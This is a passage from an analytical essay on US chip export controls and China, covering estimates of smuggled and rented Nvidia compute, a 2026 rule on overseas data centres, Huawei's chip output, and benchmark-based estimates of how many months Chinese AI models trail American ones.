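Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. It first collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for errors and then scaled them up, assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave 530,000. For the second method, Epoch estimated how many dealers sold restricted chips inside China and how many chips each dealer handled, which gave 700,000.

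Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. In an audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, but it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. At the prices in these two cases, Epoch's 660,000 would be worth $10 billion to $12 billion.

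Later reports give higher figures. Grunewald cites two people who know a Megaspeed executive and who said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The servers in the Supermicro case hold about 141,000 H100-equivalents and would need over 100 megawatts. By that rough measure, 1.5 gigawatts could mean as many as 2 million H100-equivalents.

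SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources, but public customs data also suggest a large trade. China records imports by where a product was made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Some of it is ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that much of it is AI hardware. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds a smaller gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

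Amodei was right that a trade of this size would be hard to hide, since auditors, reporters and prosecutors all found parts of it. But most of them found it after the chips had moved, and finding it didn't bring the chips back. The smugglers also split the $10 billion among many companies and deals, so they never had to hide it all at once.

The smuggled total of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but about a third of the compute inside China. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is fair as a description of Nvidia's sales. If the highest reading of the SemiAnalysis figure is correct, smuggling alone has given China the millions of chips that Amodei wanted to deny it. Even then, the United States would have about eight times as much compute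 as China at the end of 2026.

The leading Chinese developers have evidently gained access to some restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Six models released since April 2026 contain numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, while earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper chips. This is evidence that the companies trained on Blackwells, but not that they smuggled them, because they could have rented the chips abroad.

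### Renting what China could not import

Renting chips was legal and probably supplied China with more compute than smuggling did. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Training mostly requires fast connections between chips in the same building, and their distance from the engineers matters much less, though Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data.

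Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI compute. Zakaria's count implies 36 per cent, and ChinaTechNews cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 25 per cent. The institute expected overseas rentals to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. Chinese companies would then be renting as much compute abroad as they had from all sources at the start of 2026.

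The institute made that projection before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule on 16 November 2026. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on the processing score used in the 2022 rule. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a little more than a third the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

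Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. Chinese technology companies have warned of delays.

The threshold covers a single data centre or several that work together as one. A Chinese company might therefore stay below it by renting small amounts in many separate places, which would be enough to run models but not to train a large one. According to ChinaTechNews, another gap is that the rule controls the supply of hardware rather than renting. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate has not. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can legally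 build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

If the rule works, it will have a larger effect than any recent change to chip sales. Taking away the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies already rent would have widened the American lead at the start of 2026 from about five times to eight. The rule would also stop the much larger growth expected in 2027.

### Whether the controls build up Huawei

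Chip controls may buy time now but lose time later. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, which can use the money to improve their chips. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese makers' share reached 41 per cent. Zakaria counts about twice as much compute from Chinese makers as from legal imports.

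Chinese chipmakers' market share exaggerates their strength, because it also rises when a government keeps competitors out. Many of their chips may also have come from Taiwan. Huawei used a front company to obtain nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Zakaria counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. A 910C contains two dies, so these chips needed about 1.9 million dies in total. McGuire thinks Chinese factories may have made few or none of them.

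McGuire's main reply compares the total computing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia make each year. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, and kept growing quickly, it would produce 5 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In his central case, the share falls from under 3 per cent to 1 per cent by 2027. Huawei's output grows in both cases, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

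More recent evidence is somewhat better for Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put its output at roughly 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which matches McGuire's generous case for 2026 rather than his central one. Huawei has also brought forward its plans for new chips. Somala and Bye still think Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030, because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. Those controls include American and allied limits on chipmaking equipment, so the reply to the objection depends on these limits as well as the ban on chips.

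The possible loss is small compared with the number of chips at stake. Grunewald expected Huawei to supply about a quarter of China's new compute in 2026, or 200,000 H100-equivalents. Even if none of those chips would have existed without the controls, they would replace less than a quarter of the H200s that the United States licensed that year. Chinese chipmakers also cannot meet demand. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is working at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips, so an imported Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's compute instead of taking a sale from Huawei.

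The objection is stronger over a longer period. After four years of restrictions, Chinese companies have learned not to rely on American suppliers, and Beijing turned away the H200s partly to protect its own industry. Washington probably can't reverse this shift by selling more chips now. Huawei will probably be too small for the shift to matter much before 2030, so the harm depends mainly on when very powerful AI arrives.

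### What China would have bought anyway

These counts don't measure how many chips the controls kept out. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the restrictions, according to McGuire. If China had bought that share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have imported 4 to 5 million. It obtained about 1.9 million foreign chips, including smuggled and rented ones. With the larger imports and China's own production, the American lead would have been about threefold rather than fivefold, a difference of three to six months by the formula.

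This is only a rough guide, because Nvidia's earlier Chinese revenue included gaming chips and American demand for AI chips has since grown enormously. When McGuire wrote, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much as Chinese ones on AI data centres. He blames the shortage of chips for most of that difference. If he is right, Chinese companies would have bought many more chips without the controls, and the controls have gained at least those three to six months. If Chinese companies mainly lacked money, the controls have gained less time.

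## How far Chinese models trail, and what their makers say

A chip shortage gives the United States time only if it delays Chinese models. Most estimates since 2023 put those models four to eight months behind American ones. Researchers have a harder time determining how much of that lag comes from the export controls.

### Turning test scores into months

Researchers measure the lag by giving many models the same tests, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when American models passed the best Chinese score. Epoch AI does this for every day, using its Epoch Capabilities Index. It takes the best Chinese score up to that day and counts back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a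 Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

By this rule the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. The scores are uncertain by about three points either way. Since late 2024 the best American score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so three points equals about two and a half months of progress.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro at about eight months. It tested the model in April 2026 and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. Epoch's rule could give a shorter lag for the same result. The best American score on Epoch's index barely changed between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so under that rule a Chinese model that matched GPT-5 in April would be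 only five months behind.

### Small gaps on easy tests

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI's results help explain why one estimate of the lag is two months and another is eight.

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
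| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Three mathematics contests | Yes | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

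V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, on six of the nine tests, but trailed it by 33 to 39 points on the other three. CAISI combines the results into a single ability score, on which GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points. This means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If V4 solves an easier task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99 per cent of the time, so the same lead in ability produces a gap of only nine percentage points.

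Two of the three tests on which V4 did worst are not public, so outsiders cannot check them. CAISI weights five subjects equally, so those two account for 30 per cent of the total weight across the nine tests. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. But developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen, and CAISI committed to its tests before it had results. An outside foundation wrote the abstract puzzles. V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, although CAISI estimated that score from only some of the tasks. A second tester would be useful because of the secrecy, but the secrecy is a poor reason to prefer the tests DeepSeek chose for itself.

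Other comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put it at 2.7 per cent on a public leaderboard. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported a new low of around 3 per cent.

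A percentage gap in scores is a poor measure of time, because it depends on where the scale starts and doesn't account for how fast the leader is improving. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. That is only 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score, but at 14 points a year it amounts to seven months of progress. Epoch itself estimated the average lag at four months.

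Chinese models trail by fewer months than they did in 2024, but by more points. In May 2024, when the lag was 14 months, the best Chinese model was roughly level with GPT-4, and the best American model a month later scored only about four points more. By early 2026 the lag was much shorter, but the gap had doubled to eight points because American models were improving much faster than before. The lag in months matters more to anyone who wants time to prepare, while the gap in points matters more in a contest between the two countries' models on a given day.

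### Whether Kimi K3 erased the lead

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked K3 third overall, slightly behind those two. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, so by these rankings China was only weeks behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that "China has caught up in frontier AI".

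Moonshot claimed less for K3 than its admirers did. It said in a statement quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that the model's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". Clark found K3 brittle in places and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. But scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, places K3 at the frontier in optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, which is useful to a company short of chips.

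A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. They also gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 failed to use any of them to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models succeeded with 20 on average.

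These performance gaps are large, but they probably represent a lag of less than six months. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model released in June, matched the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both of the joint cyber tests, so it had presumably passed the level that Anthropic reached in February.

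The joint test covered only cyber tasks, and the institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Moonshot's October upgrade deliberately limits the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so future cyber tests may be a poor guide to the general lag. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi guessed that K3's overall lag was six months, and at least four. He added that the lag was fewer months than before, but that more now happens in each month.

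Other estimates from 2026 overlap with his. The Decoder reports that UK AISI had already put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A CNAS report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation in September gives a range of three to 12 months, but it cites models from early in the year, so it is less recent than the September date suggests.

### Why a lag is not a delay

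Measuring the delay that the export controls cause would require knowing how far Chinese models would trail if China could buy any chip. Researchers also can't use Epoch's index to compare the lag before and after the controls, because its data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rule. A six-month lag could be nine months lost to the chip shortage minus three recovered by copying American models. It could equally result from a lack of money, with no added delay from the controls.

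Developers copy mainly through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The developer pays once for a difficult answer and can then reuse it, which saves scarce computing power.

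An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The documents do not show which account is right, since many concern small models for particular jobs rather than the flagship models that determine the lag. The official's account would also suit a government that wants to explain why its chip controls have not produced a longer lead.

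If distillation does shorten the lag, the measured figure understates how far a lack of chips would hold China back by itself. Detailed evidence is scarce, but the arithmetic also suggests this. A fivefold gap in compute, roughly the gap at the start of 2026, should produce a lag of seven to 14 months, and most of that year's measurements are seven months or less. The measured lags may also be short because Chinese companies concentrated their chips on a few models, or the formula may be too crude.

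The lag also looks shorter than it is when comparisons leave out models that American companies haven't released. The rankings that put K3 third, for example, left out Anthropic's Mythos. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the true gap in an earlier case at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February 2026. Released models alone suggest a lag of under two months, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out that April and scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The six-month figure is more relevant to Amodei's argument, which depends on who first has very powerful AI, whether or not they sell it. Chinese developers also can't distil a model they have no access to.

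A lack of money also held back Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2. CAISI reports that the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025, enough to rent about 6,000 chips for a year at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. Z.ai would therefore have trailed the American companies even if Nvidia had been free to sell it any chip. But Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July it was worth $65 billion. If it still can't get enough compute, a lack of money is now a weaker explanation.

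### What the developers report

Chinese developers know what is holding them back, but they have reasons to slant their accounts. A company can blame chips for delays that have other causes, or play down a shortage to reassure investors. Speaking under his own name, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng blamed the chip embargo rather than a lack of money, but he didn't say how long a delay the embargo had caused.

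Tencent's president, Martin Lau, came closer to doing so on an earnings call on 18 November 2026, two days after Washington filed its rule on overseas data centres. Lau said both renting and building computing capacity faced constraints, which would inevitably affect training. The next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might therefore take longer in the short term, according to TMTPost's *Tencent may need longer to launch its next model* (2026). He also said computing efficiency was rising quickly every year and Chinese suppliers would gradually take on some of the work of running models.

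Outsiders can check Lau's forecast against Tencent's release dates. Tencent has released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months this year, according to ifeng's *Tencent: chip limits mean longer training for next model* (2026). The latest, Hy4, came out in November, so at the usual pace its successor would follow around January 2027. A later release would not clearly prove a chip shortage, because bigger models take longer to train on the same number of chips, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reports that Tencent's researchers are also aiming for a much bigger model.

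Three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. The company announced that demand was approaching the limit of its computing capacity, according to Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*. This fits the view that a chip shortage affects how many people can use a Chinese model more than whether the model exists. The episode is only modest evidence about the controls, because a sudden rush of customers can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips.

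The most specific claims about delay come from anonymous sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites them as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Moonshot has not lost it yet, because existing data centres still have time to obtain licences.

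Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if every new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models arrive five months behind. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from five months to 11 before the next model appears, and averages eight. If it releases one a year, its lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. China's overall lag would grow less if other developers released good models in between, but the rule covers them too.

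Two people said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it had not done so by the 26th. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets this model match others about three times its size or more.

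*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware analysis, warns that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. That gap would be only slightly wider than the one CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 in April, and well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. The anonymous accounts from Moonshot and Z.ai also imply a wider gap in 2027 but don't quantify it.

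Even if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell why. American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation in the same months that Washington moved against overseas data centres, and either change could slow a Chinese developer. Z.ai's delay began before the new rule took effect on 19 November, so the rule can't have caused it. The next releases from Tencent and Moonshot will be more informative if the companies disclose how many chips they used and where those chips were.
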